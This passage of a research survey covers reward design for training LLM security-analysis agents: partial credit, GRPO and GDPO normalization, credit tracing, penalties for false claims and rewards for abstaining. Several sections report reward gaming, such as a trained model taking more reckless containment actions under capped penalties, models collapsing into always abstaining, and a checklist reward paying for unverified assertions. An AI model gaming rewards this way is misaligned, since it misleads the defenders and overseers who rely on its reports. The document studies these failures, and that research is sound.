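Credit for the verdict does no harm in this case, because every report earns the same amount. If the agent sometimes got the verdict wrong, a heavy weight on it could outweigh the credit for the rarer finding. The plain-text indicators are a bigger problem. If each sub-finding is worth the same, about three quarters of the variance in scores comes from which plain-text indicators a report missed, and a quarter from whether it found the hidden address, so training would mostly teach the agent to stop making small slips.

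A pass/fail reward puts much more weight on recovering the hidden address, since no report can pass without it. About 7% of this agent's reports would be complete, and 45% of groups of eight would contain at least one complete report, which is enough for training to make progress. If the agent recovered the hidden address only 1% of the time, the share of groups with a complete report would fall to about 6%.

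VeRPO's formula would shift most of the weight to the hidden address. With the settings from Wang and colleagues' worked examples, finding it would earn about 19 times as much credit as finding one plain-text indicator. Report B, which has the verdict and all three plain-text indicators, would score 0.17, while a report with only the verdict and the hidden address would score 0.86. This weighting may be sensible for directing learning, but it is a strange measure of usefulness, because a defender could block more with B. It would also give a large reward for a lucky guess at the hidden address.

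A milder correction would average the scores within each difficulty level and then across levels, so that the three plain-text indicators together would count as much as the hidden address. This resembles using VeRPO's denominator without its numerator, a variant that Wang and colleagues didn't test.

Neither correction helps when every report in a group misses the hidden address.

### How far the evidence reaches

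There is little direct evidence from security analysis. Kim and colleagues' model improved only on the easier indicators, but they had no pass/fail run for comparison, so it is unclear whether partial credit was the reason.

*VULPO*, the experiment on software vulnerabilities, made a more useful comparison. Crediting location and reasoning improved its results, which suggests that partial credit doesn't always distract a model from the main task. But because of the gate, the model could earn that credit only if it got the core finding right.

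The rest is inferred from work on formatting constraints and competition programs, which are imperfect comparisons. Shang and colleagues treat a response that meets one of two constraints as a failure, and a program that passes 90% of its tests is still broken. But a report with three of the four real addresses is useful, so a model that stops improving there has still learned something useful. Wang and colleagues also distinguish their setting, where each answer is a complete program, from agents that plan and use tools over many steps. Such agents have to divide a limited number of turns between findings, which could make easy and hard parts compete more than they do in a single program.

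Jiang and colleagues' mathematics experiment is closer to an investigation with dependent steps, and crediting each correct intermediate answer produced lower scores there than crediting only the last one. The missing test for script analysis is fairly simple. It would involve training the same starting model under each of three rewards (equal credit, reweighted credit and pass/fail) and recording recall separately for plain-text and reconstructed indicators, because an overall average could rise under all three even if the agent never learned to work through a loop.

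## Combining separate scores into one training signal

When GRPO turns scores into advantages, it divides by the group's standard deviation. This removes information about how much better one report was than another, even if the scores were carefully weighted.

### Two correct findings count the same as one

Suppose a reward has two parts, each worth 0 or 1, and each group contains two rollouts. The designer adds the parts and passes the total to GRPO.

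| Totals in the group | Differences from the mean | Sample standard deviation | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.5 and +0.5 | 0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | 1.41 | −0.71 and +0.71 |

In a group of two where one report has neither part right, the other gets the same advantage whether it has one part right or both. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that GRPO is poorly suited to decomposed rewards. The effect is most extreme in a group of two because dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference. In larger groups, reports with different totals get different advantages, but reports with the same total still get the same advantage, whichever parts they got right.

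Their alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), changes the order of the steps:

1. For each part of the reward, subtract the group's mean for that part and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Add up the results for each rollout, multiplied by weights if the designer wants them.
3. Normalize these sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more parts doesn't make the updates larger.

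In the group with totals of 0 and 1, both rollouts have the same score on one part, so that part contributes nothing and the advantages are still ±0.71 after the second step. In the group with totals of 0 and 2, each part contributes ±0.71, so the advantages are ±1.41.

GDPO can also distinguish between reports with equal total scores. Suppose eight agents look for one plain-text address and one hidden address. Five find only the plain-text address, one finds only the hidden address, and two find neither.

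| Report | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO, before batch normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text address only (5 reports) | 1 | +0.58 | +0.40 |
| Hidden address only (1 report) | 1 | +0.58 | +1.35 |
| Neither (2 reports) | 0 | −1.73 | −1.67 |

The rarer finding earns more than three times the push, much as it did when VeRPO reweighted tests by difficulty.

GDPO doesn't always distinguish between rollouts with the same total score. Liu and colleagues say it gives non-zero advantages when three rollouts score (1, 1, 0) on one part and (0, 0, 1) on the other, but their formula gives zero because the advantages from the two parts cancel. The same happens whenever two equally weighted parts add up to the same total in every rollout.

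### GDPO against GRPO

Liu and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, first tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model has to request the right function with the right parameters. The correctness score ranged from −3 to 3, and the format score was 0 or 1. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 4,000 examples with four rollouts each and averaged the results of five runs on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

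| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With a model twice the size, GDPO's lead shrank to 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

The second task was competition mathematics, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. GDPO's largest advantage over GRPO in accuracy was on AIME, a difficult American competition, where the smallest model scored 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. That model had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO mainly avoided a loss of accuracy while making the answers much shorter.

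A third experiment trained a model to write programs. The reward combined the share of tests passed with a length limit and credit for running without errors. Pass rates under the two algorithms were within one percentage point of each other on all four benchmarks, and GDPO's programs crashed or failed to compile 0.7 to 2 percentage points less often. GDPO helped in these experiments, but mostly modestly, and none of the experiments involved a report with many sub-findings.

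*Two is better than one* (2026) provides some independent support for normalizing scores separately. It compared this with adding the two scores before normalizing, and kept everything else the same. Accuracy stayed at its peak through training with separate normalization, but peaked early and then declined when the scores were added first.

### Weight, range and spread

When a designer adds up the parts first, GRPO's advantage for rollout *i* is

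advantage_i = Σ_k w_k (r_ik − mean of part k) / (standard deviation of the total)

Here r_ik is the rollout's score on part k and w_k is that part's weight. The typical size of a part's contribution is therefore its weight times the standard deviation of its scores within the group. A score's range limits how large that standard deviation can be, so a score from −3 to 3 can vary six times as much as one from 0 to 1. But a verdict that every report gets right has no influence, whatever its weight, because its scores don't differ.

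Kim and colleagues' reward for script analysis gives precision and recall the same nominal weight of 4, but their actual weights can differ. In the group B, B, C, D from earlier, the weighted scores have a standard deviation of about 1.6 for precision and about 1.1 for recall, so precision has nearly one and a half times the influence. In another group, recall could have more influence.

A weight can also have no effect. If only one part of the reward varies within a group, multiplying that part by 10 or by 0.01 multiplies the standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages don't change. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) analyzes this for a main goal and a secondary one. When the main goal is rarely achieved, most groups contain no response that achieves it, so responses that meet only the secondary goal get the full advantage however small its weight. For example, a weight of 0.01 for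 correct formatting, which a designer may intend only to break ties, would determine the whole update in groups where every agent misses every address.

GDPO applies its weights after normalizing each part, so they don't cancel within a group. Even so, when Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length in the mathematics task from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, the share of overlong answers hardly changed under either algorithm. It clearly rose only at 0.25. They attribute this to the length limit being much easier to satisfy than the mathematics, which led the model to optimize for length first despite the lower weight.

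A gate that gave a short answer its length point only if it was also correct worked better. Under GDPO, the gate raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its 55.4% before training, but the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under GRPO, it raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%, and 29.2% of answers were too long. For a script report, this suggests making credit for presentation depend on a correct finding instead of searching for a small enough weight.

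### Leaving small differences small

The division also turns small inconsistencies in an LLM judge's scores into full-sized advantages, so Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave it out in *Long-MDR*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter research agent that searches the web and examines images over up to 75 turns. An LLM judge scores the final answer from 0 to 1, with partial credit because many answers are lists or descriptions. Its scores vary slightly when it scores the same answer again.

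Their training uses REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which compares each rollout with the average of the others:

advantage_i = r_i − (average reward of the other rollouts)

Two answers that score 0.80 and 0.30 get advantages of +0.50 and −0.50. If the scores differ by only 0.02, the advantages are +0.02 and −0.02. GRPO would give ±0.71 in both cases.

The difference also affects the small penalties in their reward, such as the 0.1 penalty for repeating a search. Suppose sixteen rollouts give equally good answers, but one repeats a search. RLOO gives that rollout an advantage of −0.1. GRPO would give it −3.9, because the repeated search is the only difference in the group.

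Tai and colleagues don't report a run with the division restored, so their benchmark results say nothing about this choice in particular. Other experiments do compare the two:

- *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both quality and variety when a learned reward model gave noisy, closely spaced scores. It made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise.
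- *AlphaBet* (2026) trained agents to forecast events. The division made their probabilities too extreme, but removing it didn't significantly change how often their top choice was right.
- *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained recommendation models on the share of people who had named an item. With the division, an item named by one person out of 40 could earn the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One run diverged, though another trained normally once the researchers controlled the length of the lists, and they describe the problem as a worst case.

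The tool-calling run in which the model never learned the format contrasts with these results. Liu and colleagues take it as a sign that removing the division can make training unstable. A more specific explanation may be that the two scores have different ranges. Ordinary GRPO gives a full-sized update to a group whose responses differ only in format. Without the division, that group's update can be several times smaller than one from a group whose responses differ in correctness, so correctness dominates the batch. A run with both scores on the same range would test this.

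GDPO has the opposite weakness, because it divides each part by its own standard deviation. Suppose half the reports in a group have the right address, for 1 point, and a judge scores the explanation 0.74 in half the reports and 0.70 in the other half, for no good reason. If the judge's scores are unrelated to whether the address is right, the address contributes ±1.00 to a GRPO advantage and the judge's noise contributes ±0.04. Under GDPO, each contributes ±1.00, so a report with the right address and the lower judge score gets an advantage of 0, the same as a report with the wrong address and the higher score.

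For a report that mixes exact values with judged explanations, a sensible starting point is to score every part on the same range, choose the weights, and subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The weights then keep their intended effect, and small fluctuations in the judge's scores stay small. However, real but small differences between reports in a group also produce only small updates. This also doesn't correct the judge's errors. If noise puts the worse of two reports ahead, the update is smaller but still goes in the wrong direction.

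### Crediting the step that earned it

All of these methods still give each rollout a single advantage, so the real and invented addresses in report C get the same one even though the verifier scored them separately. The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on assigning credit, describes agents that take from 10 to more than 100 turns. A wrong tool call on the third turn gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct calls after it.

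Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICT*, start from the fact that a program which checks an agent's work usually makes several separate checks before it returns a score. Verifier-Instrumented Credit Tracing (VICT) uses those checks to decide which actions deserve credit:

1. A developer rewrites the verifier so that it reports each check. The method uses the checks only if together they reproduce the original score, including on deliberately altered attempts.
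2. A program links actions to checks through the log. An action gets a link if, for example, it changed or revealed a value that the check reads, or if it submitted the result.
3. For a rollout that did better than its group, the method looks for a small set of passed checks without which the score would have been lower. For one that did worse, it looks for failed checks whose repair would have raised the score. This only requires recalculating the score, not running the agent again.
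4. The linked actions get a limited correction on top of the rollout's ordinary advantage. If the log doesn't support a link, the method makes no correction.

They tested it on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, where an agent must find and buy a product that meets several requirements. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| How the training assigned credit | ALFWorld | WebShop |
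|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only (GRPO) | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Reward for each check | 88.6% | 78.2% |
| VICT with randomized links | 79.4% | 67.3% |
| VICT | 93.7% | 83.6% |

Rewarding each check scored 11 to 12 points higher than rewarding only the outcome, which is good evidence for partial credit on tasks like these. Assigning the credit to the right actions added another 5 points. Almost all of that gain disappeared when the researchers randomized the links between checks and actions, so giving different actions different advantages doesn't explain it alone. The best earlier methods for step-level credit reached 91.4% on ALFWorld and 76.2% on WebShop.

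For each environment, a developer has to write 118 to 238 lines of code, which took 6.5 to 11.5 hours, and training took 12% to 17% longer on these two benchmarks. A link also shows only that an action affected something the verifier checked, not that it caused the success. Script analysis seems well suited to this method, because a program can search the log for the tool output in which `example.net/config` first appeared. A program can't check an LLM judge's overall opinion of an explanation this way, and Li, Zhang and colleagues say their method is less suited to such judgments.

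Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, use the model's own judgment instead. The designer lists the skills a task requires and gives each one a weight. After each rollout, the model grades itself on every skill from 1 to 5 and names the turn that decided how that skill went. The training then divides the rollout's reward R among the skills:

share for skill k = R × (grade for k − 1) / (sum of all grades, each minus 1)

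It compares each share with the group's average for that skill and concentrates the resulting advantage around the turn the model named.

For example, two rollouts might each earn a reward of 0.4 on a science experiment. The first collects the right materials (grade 5) but misreads the result (grade 1), while the second collects the wrong materials (grade 1) but reads the result correctly (grade 5). GRPO gives both an advantage of zero because their rewards are equal. With a separate advantage for each step, the first rollout gets +0.2 for collecting and −0.2 for interpreting, and the second gets the opposite, so training can reinforce the step each rollout did well.

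The shares always add up to R, so the model can't raise its total reward by grading itself generously. But a rollout with a reward of zero earns no credit for any step, even one executed well. A complete success can also earn less for a skill than a partial success that handled it equally well. For example, a rollout that earns 1 with grades of 5 and 5 gets 0.5 for each skill, while one that earns 0.6 with grades of 5 and 1 gets 0.6 for the first skill. The update then favours the partial success's handling of that skill.

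Terzolo and colleagues, at the freelancing company Upwork, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks. Their full method's best validation reward was 11.5 points higher than GRPO's on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated experiments, and 9.8 points higher on FrozenLake, a grid with hidden rules and dangerous squares. The confidence intervals for these gains exclude zero but don't cover variation between training runs. The method also lets the model reflect on failed rollouts and retry them, and trains it on the successful retries, so the gains don't measure the effect of splitting the reward alone.

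The gains were within the noise on HotpotQA, whose questions require several searches, and on DeepResearch, whose tasks require long reports with sources. DeepResearch is the closest of the four to a multi-part technical report. Terzolo and colleagues attribute its result to short rollouts, about eight turns on average, and to grades for different skills that tended to rise and fall together, leaving little to separate. They also advise choosing skills that correspond to stages of the work, such as searching and then extracting evidence. With broad abilities such as "reasoning" and "tool use", the model tended to name the same turn for all of them, and the method reverted to giving the whole rollout one score.

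## How heavily to penalize a false claim

Designers penalize invented findings by very different amounts. Kim and colleagues reduce a report's recall score when it contains false indicators, while the binary factuality reward drops to zero after a single contradiction. The larger the penalty, the more confident a model must be in a finding for stating it to raise the expected reward. If the penalty is too small, guessing raises the expected reward, and if it is too large, the model can learn to say nothing.

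### The break-even chance

Suppose a correct claim earns 1 point, a false claim loses c points and silence earns 0. A claim with a probability p of being right then earns on average

p − (1 − p)c

This is more than silence earns when

p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 0.5, making a claim raises the expected reward if the claim has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. The threshold is one half at a penalty of 1 and three quarters at a penalty of 3. A designer who wants an agent to report only the addresses it is at least 90% sure of needs a penalty of 9.

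Some rewards also give a score, a, for saying "unknown". A claim then pays when

p > (c + a) / (1 + c)

A charge for "unknown" makes a negative and lowers the bar:

| Penalty for a false claim | Bar if "unknown" scores 0 | Bar if "unknown" costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 85% |

When a false claim and "unknown" both reduce the reward by 0.5, a guess can never score worse than "unknown". The penalty for "unknown" matters only where the agent has to fill in a field, since otherwise it can leave the finding out without losing any reward.

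If the total penalty for false claims is capped, an agent that has reached the cap can add more claims without losing points, however unlikely they are to be true. Suppose each correct address earns 1 point and each false one loses 0.5, with the total penalty capped at 1 point. The agent reaches the cap after two false claims. A report that lists 40 addresses, each with a 5% chance of being right, would contain 2 correct addresses and 38 false ones on average. It would score −17 without the cap and +1 with it.

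Under this rule, the penalty needed for the four reports on the invented script also depends on which ranking we want. If only the indicators count, B scores 3, C scores 3 − 2c, and D, which found nothing, scores 0. Any positive penalty c ranks B above C, which is enough to discourage the invented addresses. Ranking C below D requires a penalty above 1.5.

GRPO complicates the rule because it divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two where one rollout makes a claim and the other makes none, the advantages are ±0.71 whatever the penalty is. A claim therefore has a positive expected advantage only if it is right more than half the time, even with a penalty of 0.1. In very large groups, the threshold returns to c / (1 + c) for a penalty of c, provided that the group contains rollouts with correct claims, false claims and no claim. If seven rollouts in a group of eight make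 a false claim and one says "unknown", the one that says "unknown" gets an advantage of +2.47 at any penalty.

### A reward that favours acting

Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, released a simulated security incident in which false claims take the form of actions. An attacker starts with a phishing email, steals credentials, moves to another machine, reaches the company's data and tries to take it. The agent has 15 steps to read logs, alerts and emails, stop the attack and submit a report. It can isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user's account. Some of the material contains text that the attacker planted to mislead it. A program computes the reward from four parts:

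| Part | Score |
|---|---|
| Attribution | +1 for each correct field about the attack, −0.5 for each "unknown" |
| Containment | +1 for each correct action, −0.5 for each false one, with a cap for each category |
| Planted text | −2 each time the agent acts on planted content after reading it |
| Efficiency | −0.1 for each step |

Only actions the agent carries out count towards containment, so writing "isolate this machine" in the report earns no credit. The reward does not penalize missed containment.

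Barnes wanted false actions to be penalized more than inaction, because isolating the wrong server can take down a working service. But an agent gives up twice as much reward by missing a real target as it loses by acting on a wrong one. The break-even rule therefore favors acting when the chance of being right is above one in three, or above 40% if the action takes an extra step. Once the agent reaches the cap, only the step penalty still applies, and the threshold falls to 10%.

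For attribution, whether the agent should guess depends on the score for a wrong field, which Barnes doesn't state. If a wrong field scores 0 or loses up to 0.5, the agent should always guess. If it loses 1, the agent should guess whenever it has more than a 25% chance of being right.

In *Frontier security agents lack restraint*, Barnes (2026) ran eight models, released between September 2025 and February 2026, through 40 episodes each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of false actions, taking one in 45% of episodes, but also the lowest average reward, 2.37. DeepSeek 3.2 had the highest average reward, 3.45, and took a false action in 65% of episodes. A fuller breakdown complicates the apparent conclusion that the reward favours recklessness. The table shows five of the eight models, and its fourth column is calculated from the second and third.

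| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a false action | Share of acting episodes with a false action | False actions per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45.0% | 86% | 0.69 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45.0% | 72% | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65.0% | 70% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 0.45 |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0.79 |

Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek 3.2 were about equally accurate when they acted. Sonnet had a lower rate of false actions because it acted less often. In 15 of its 40 episodes, it investigated and submitted a report but contained nothing, and the attacker took data in all 15. DeepSeek's higher reward therefore partly reflects attacks it stopped.

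The penalty was still too small to encourage restraint in any of these models. Even Opus 4.6, which took 0.79 false actions for every correct one, was right 56% of the time and earned about +0.34 per action before the cap and the step charge. Cutting its correct and false actions by the same proportion would have lowered its reward, even though the false actions could take down working services.

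The estimates are imprecise because each model was run for only 40 episodes. The 95% confidence intervals for the rate of false actions are roughly 31% to 60% for Sonnet and 50% to 78% for DeepSeek, so they overlap. The results also changed considerably between versions of the paper. In the preprint of 3 February 2026, Sonnet 4.5 had a false-action rate of 72% and a reward of 2.76, while GPT-5.2 had the highest reward, 3.46, with a false action in 97% of episodes. Sonnet had the lowest reward in both versions.

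### A training run with capped penalties

Barnes also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on this reward with GDPO, which scales each part of a reward separately. Afterwards, the model took containment action in 75% of episodes and a false action in 70%. It contained 47.5% of the real targets, acted on planted text in 37.5% of episodes and submitted a report in only 25%. Barnes explains that the model learned to raise its reward easily by acting more often, because the penalties were capped and it still earned credit for correct actions and attributions.

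The break-even rule predicts that, but the run doesn't demonstrate it. Barnes gives no results for Qwen before training and compares the trained model with Sonnet 4.5 instead. The trained model acted in 75% of episodes. The February preprint, which reported 85% for Sonnet, concluded that the trained model had learned to act less often. After Sonnet's figure changed to 62.5%, the paper described the same 75% as acting more often.

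A hosting service's summary of *OpenSec GDPO 4B* (2026) includes figures from before training for what appears to be another run. The average reward rose from 2.72 to 3.24, and the share of episodes with a false action also rose, as the rule would predict. However, the untrained model already took containment action in 97.5% of episodes, and the summary's measure of overall wrongful containment fell slightly, from 0.525 to 0.483.

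Barnes calls the training experiments preliminary and says they don't clearly improve the model's judgment. He didn't test other penalties or try penalizing missed containment. For future training, he suggests first having the model imitate successful episodes, then penalizing missed targets once it chooses its actions well.

### Charging for long lists

The usual reason for a cap is to stop a few bad reports from producing extreme scores. *AEGIS* (Kong, Zhang et al., 2025) keeps scores in a reasonable range without a cap by dividing each report's total by the highest score available for that task. It adds separate defences against long lists of guesses.

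The task is to diagnose failures in systems where several AI agents work together. A model reads the log of a failed run and lists which agents went wrong and how, choosing from 14 types of error. The researchers created 9,533 failed runs by planting errors in successful ones, so they knew the correct answers.

Each entry in the model's list pairs an agent with a type of error, and the reward treats it as follows:

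- A correct pair earns full credit.
- A wrong pair that names a faulty agent earns partial credit, but only once for each agent.
- A wrong pair that names an error type from the answer key earns partial credit, again only once for each type.
- Any other entry is a false claim and loses points.

Two further penalties apply to the whole list. One grows each time the model repeats an agent or an error type, and the other grows with every entry beyond twice the length of the answer key.

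Suppose the key contains one pair and the model lists the right agent with all 14 types. One entry earns full credit, one wrong entry earns partial credit for the agent, and the other 12 lose points. The model also loses points for naming the agent 13 extra times and for submitting 12 entries beyond the allowance of two. Because these penalties keep growing, the confidence needed to justify another entry never drops to zero, whereas it does when penalties are capped.

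The length penalty alone wouldn't affect report C, which lists five indicators when the limit for a key of four is eight. The penalty for each false claim still has to separate C from B. As Kong and colleagues describe it, the penalty for repeats would also apply to a correct list that blames one agent for two types of error.

They used this reward to train several models with GRPO. The table shows F1 scores for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on their own test set, with supervised fine-tuning on the same data for comparison.

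| Training | Faulty agents | Complete pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 5.5 |
| GRPO | 49.7 | 6.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.5 | 16.6 |

F1 falls when a list contains many wrong entries, so the model evidently didn't learn to list everything. Kong and colleagues report no run without the extra penalties, so the model might have avoided this even without them. GRPO also improved the easier part of the task, finding the faulty agent, far more than the complete diagnosis. On an outside benchmark, it was slightly better than fine-tuning at naming faulty agents, with an F1 of 54.4 against 51.1.

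### Making "unknown" a third outcome

A reward can discourage guessing even when there is no list of items to count. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) gives a question-answering model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. The paper's baseline gives −1 for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so only the three-valued reward favours a rollout that admits ignorance over one that answers wrongly.

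They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, and gave it retrieved documents. They also tried a penalty and a bonus for answering "unknown". In the table, the break-even chance comes from the rule above, and some of the shares are calculated from the published ones.

| Score for "unknown" | Break-even chance | Correct | Unknown | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
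| −1 (baseline) | 0% | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 (TruthRL) | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Compared with the baseline, TruthRL reduced the share of correct answers by 3.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1 points. This is a net gain if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least a fifth of the reward for a correct one. On questions that almost no method could answer, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%, while the baseline model was wrong on nearly all of them.

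The rule fits one step in this table well. Raising the score for "unknown" from 0 to +0.5 should remove answers with a 50% to 75% chance of being right. Unknowns rose by 9.7 points and correct answers fell by 6.1, so about 63% of the removed answers would have been right. The fit is worse for the step from −0.5 to 0, where only about 13% of the removed answers would have been right. The model trained at −0.5 was apparently still guessing in cases where "unknown" had a higher expected reward.

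Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best score for "unknown". Their main measure is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. This equals the average reward when "unknown" scores 0, so the comparison favoured that setting. If a user valued "I don't know" at half a correct answer, the run with the bonus would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the same score on four-option medical exam questions. Before training, and without the option to say "I don't know", Granite-3.3-2B answered 46.8% correctly and Qwen3-4B 67.5%.

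| Score for "unknown" | Break-even chance | Granite: unknown | Qwen: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

At −0.5, the bar is 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, and neither model ever said it didn't know. Granite's large jump came when the bar passed its average accuracy. Qwen, which knew more, kept answering most questions even at +0.3. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the percentages are rough, but the pattern suggests that a penalty suited to one model can stop a weaker one from answering.

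On open-ended math problems, Granite said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before training, so GRPO had almost no such answers to reinforce, and the trained model never gave one. When Jha and colleagues first trained the model to imitate examples of abstaining, how often it said "I don't know" depended strongly on the reward.

### When a model stops answering

Gao, Huang and colleagues found in *KARL* (April 2026) that TruthRL's fixed scores can drive a model to abstain on everything. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. With Llama and a batch size of 64, the model soon answered "I don't know" every time. Every rollout then scored 0, and learning stopped.

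The cause is the GRPO effect described above. Early in training, many groups contained only wrong answers and admissions of ignorance, and "I don't know" gets a positive advantage in every such group. Groups that also contained a correct answer could have offset this, but they were much less common. A smaller penalty wouldn't change this.

Gao and colleagues replace the fixed scores with ones that depend on the group:

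| Response | Group with at least one correct answer | Group with none |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | – |
| Unknown | −1 | +1 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1 |

They train in two stages. In the first, half the questions use these scores and half use an ordinary pass/fail reward, under which wrong answers and admissions of ignorance receive the same reward and cause no update. This lets the model improve its answers before the pressure to abstain takes over. In the second stage, every question uses these scores.

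The results on Natural Questions were:

| Training | Llama: correct / unknown / wrong | Qwen: correct / unknown / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 |
| Pass/fail | 56.3 / 0 / 43.7 | 37.0 / 0 / 63.0 |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 |

Models trained with KARL gave more correct answers than untrained models or models trained with TruthRL's reward. They also gave more wrong answers than the TruthRL models. Of the extra answers, 60% were right for Llama and 43% for Qwen. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one, KARL is therefore better than TruthRL's reward on Llama and worse on Qwen. KARL scores higher on both models by the measure Gao and colleagues prefer, which penalizes heavy abstention.

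The two stages mattered, because Llama answered only 36.0% of questions correctly when trained with the new scores alone from the start. When the first stage used only the pass/fail reward, Llama stopped saying "I don't know" entirely and never relearned it in the second stage.

KARL's scores also imply a lower threshold for answering than TruthRL's, though the paper doesn't present them that way. Suppose seven other rollouts all answer, and each answer is right with probability p. Saying "unknown" earns +1 only if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)⁷. Answering earns +1 with probability p. The two choices break even when p is about 20%, compared with 50% under TruthRL's reward. The threshold rises as more of the other rollouts abstain, and reaches 50% when only one of them answers.

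A bar that low suits trivia better than a list of addresses to block. If one of eight agents guesses `example.net/config` correctly and the others honestly say they don't know, KARL scores those seven as if they had invented an address.

Gao and colleagues' KARL first teaches the model to answer and then to hold back, while Barnes recommends the opposite order, first teaching it to hold back and then penalizing missed targets. Only KARL's order has experimental support here, and only on questions with a single short answer. Gao and colleagues say their three outcomes are too coarse for long answers. For a report on a script, the check for a correct answer would at least need to run separately for each indicator, since a group can easily include the correct plain-text addresses but no correct account of what the loop builds.

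## Correct findings without evidence

The penalties in the previous section apply only to claims that turn out to be false, so a correct guess escapes them.

### Truth and support

A verifier can check separately whether a finding is true and whether the agent's evidence supports it. The two checks give four cases, shown here for the address that the invented script assembles in a loop.

| | Supported by the agent's evidence | Unsupported |
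|---|---|---|
| True | The agent works through the loop and reports `example.net/config` | The agent guesses `example.net/config`, or remembers it from a published report |
| False | The agent reports a decoy address from code that looks active but never runs | The agent invents `198.51.100.7` |

Strictly speaking, evidence can't establish a false claim, so a finding based on a decoy counts as "supported" if a careful analyst could have drawn the same conclusion. A reward based on matching distinguishes correct findings from false ones, but not supported findings from unsupported ones. It gives full credit for a correct guess, and it penalizes an agent that fell for a decoy as heavily as one that made up an address.

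An occasional lucky guess probably does little harm over a whole training run. If guessing is right 5% of the time and analysis 50%, the algorithm will reinforce analysis more often. But if a shortcut works nearly as well as analysis on the training tasks, or takes far fewer turns, the model can learn a method that fails on other tasks.

A model can reach a correct finding without evidence by remembering it. Kim and colleagues took their training scripts from a public collection and acknowledge that models may have seen it before. Their small model still recovered almost none of the hardest indicators, so memory probably didn't help it much.

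### Credit for an expected finding

Zloof, Shuster and colleagues (2026), in *I2C-GRPO*, describe a reward that can pay for a finding before the agent has evidence for it. Their agent investigates alerts about distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic. At each step it either asks a question about the network data or gives a verdict. Running a complete investigation for every rollout would be expensive, so the training scores each proposed step without carrying it out:

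1. Before training, three frontier models read each of 1,536 partly completed investigations and propose next steps.
2. Another model turns the proposals into a checklist of findings, such as a link between the suspicious machine and one that the attacker already controls.
3. Three models rank the findings by importance, and a program averages the rankings.
4. During training, the agent proposes eight next steps for the same investigation. A judge extracts findings from the reasoning and question in each one and matches them to the checklist.

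For a checklist of K findings, the finding in position k has weight (K + 1 − k)². The main reward is

reward = total weight of the matched findings / total weight of all K findings

The agent also gets 0.05 for correct formatting and 0.2 for asking a question.

With four findings, the weights are 16, 9, 4 and 1. If the agent asks about the most important finding, the step earns 16/30, or 0.53. If the agent also asserts the other three as facts in its reasoning, the step earns 1.0, although the agent has checked none of them. Claims that match nothing on the checklist don't lower the reward. Zloof and colleagues point out this incentive themselves, but they didn't track how many findings the agent asserted or how long its reasoning became, so we don't know whether the agent learned to exploit the reward.

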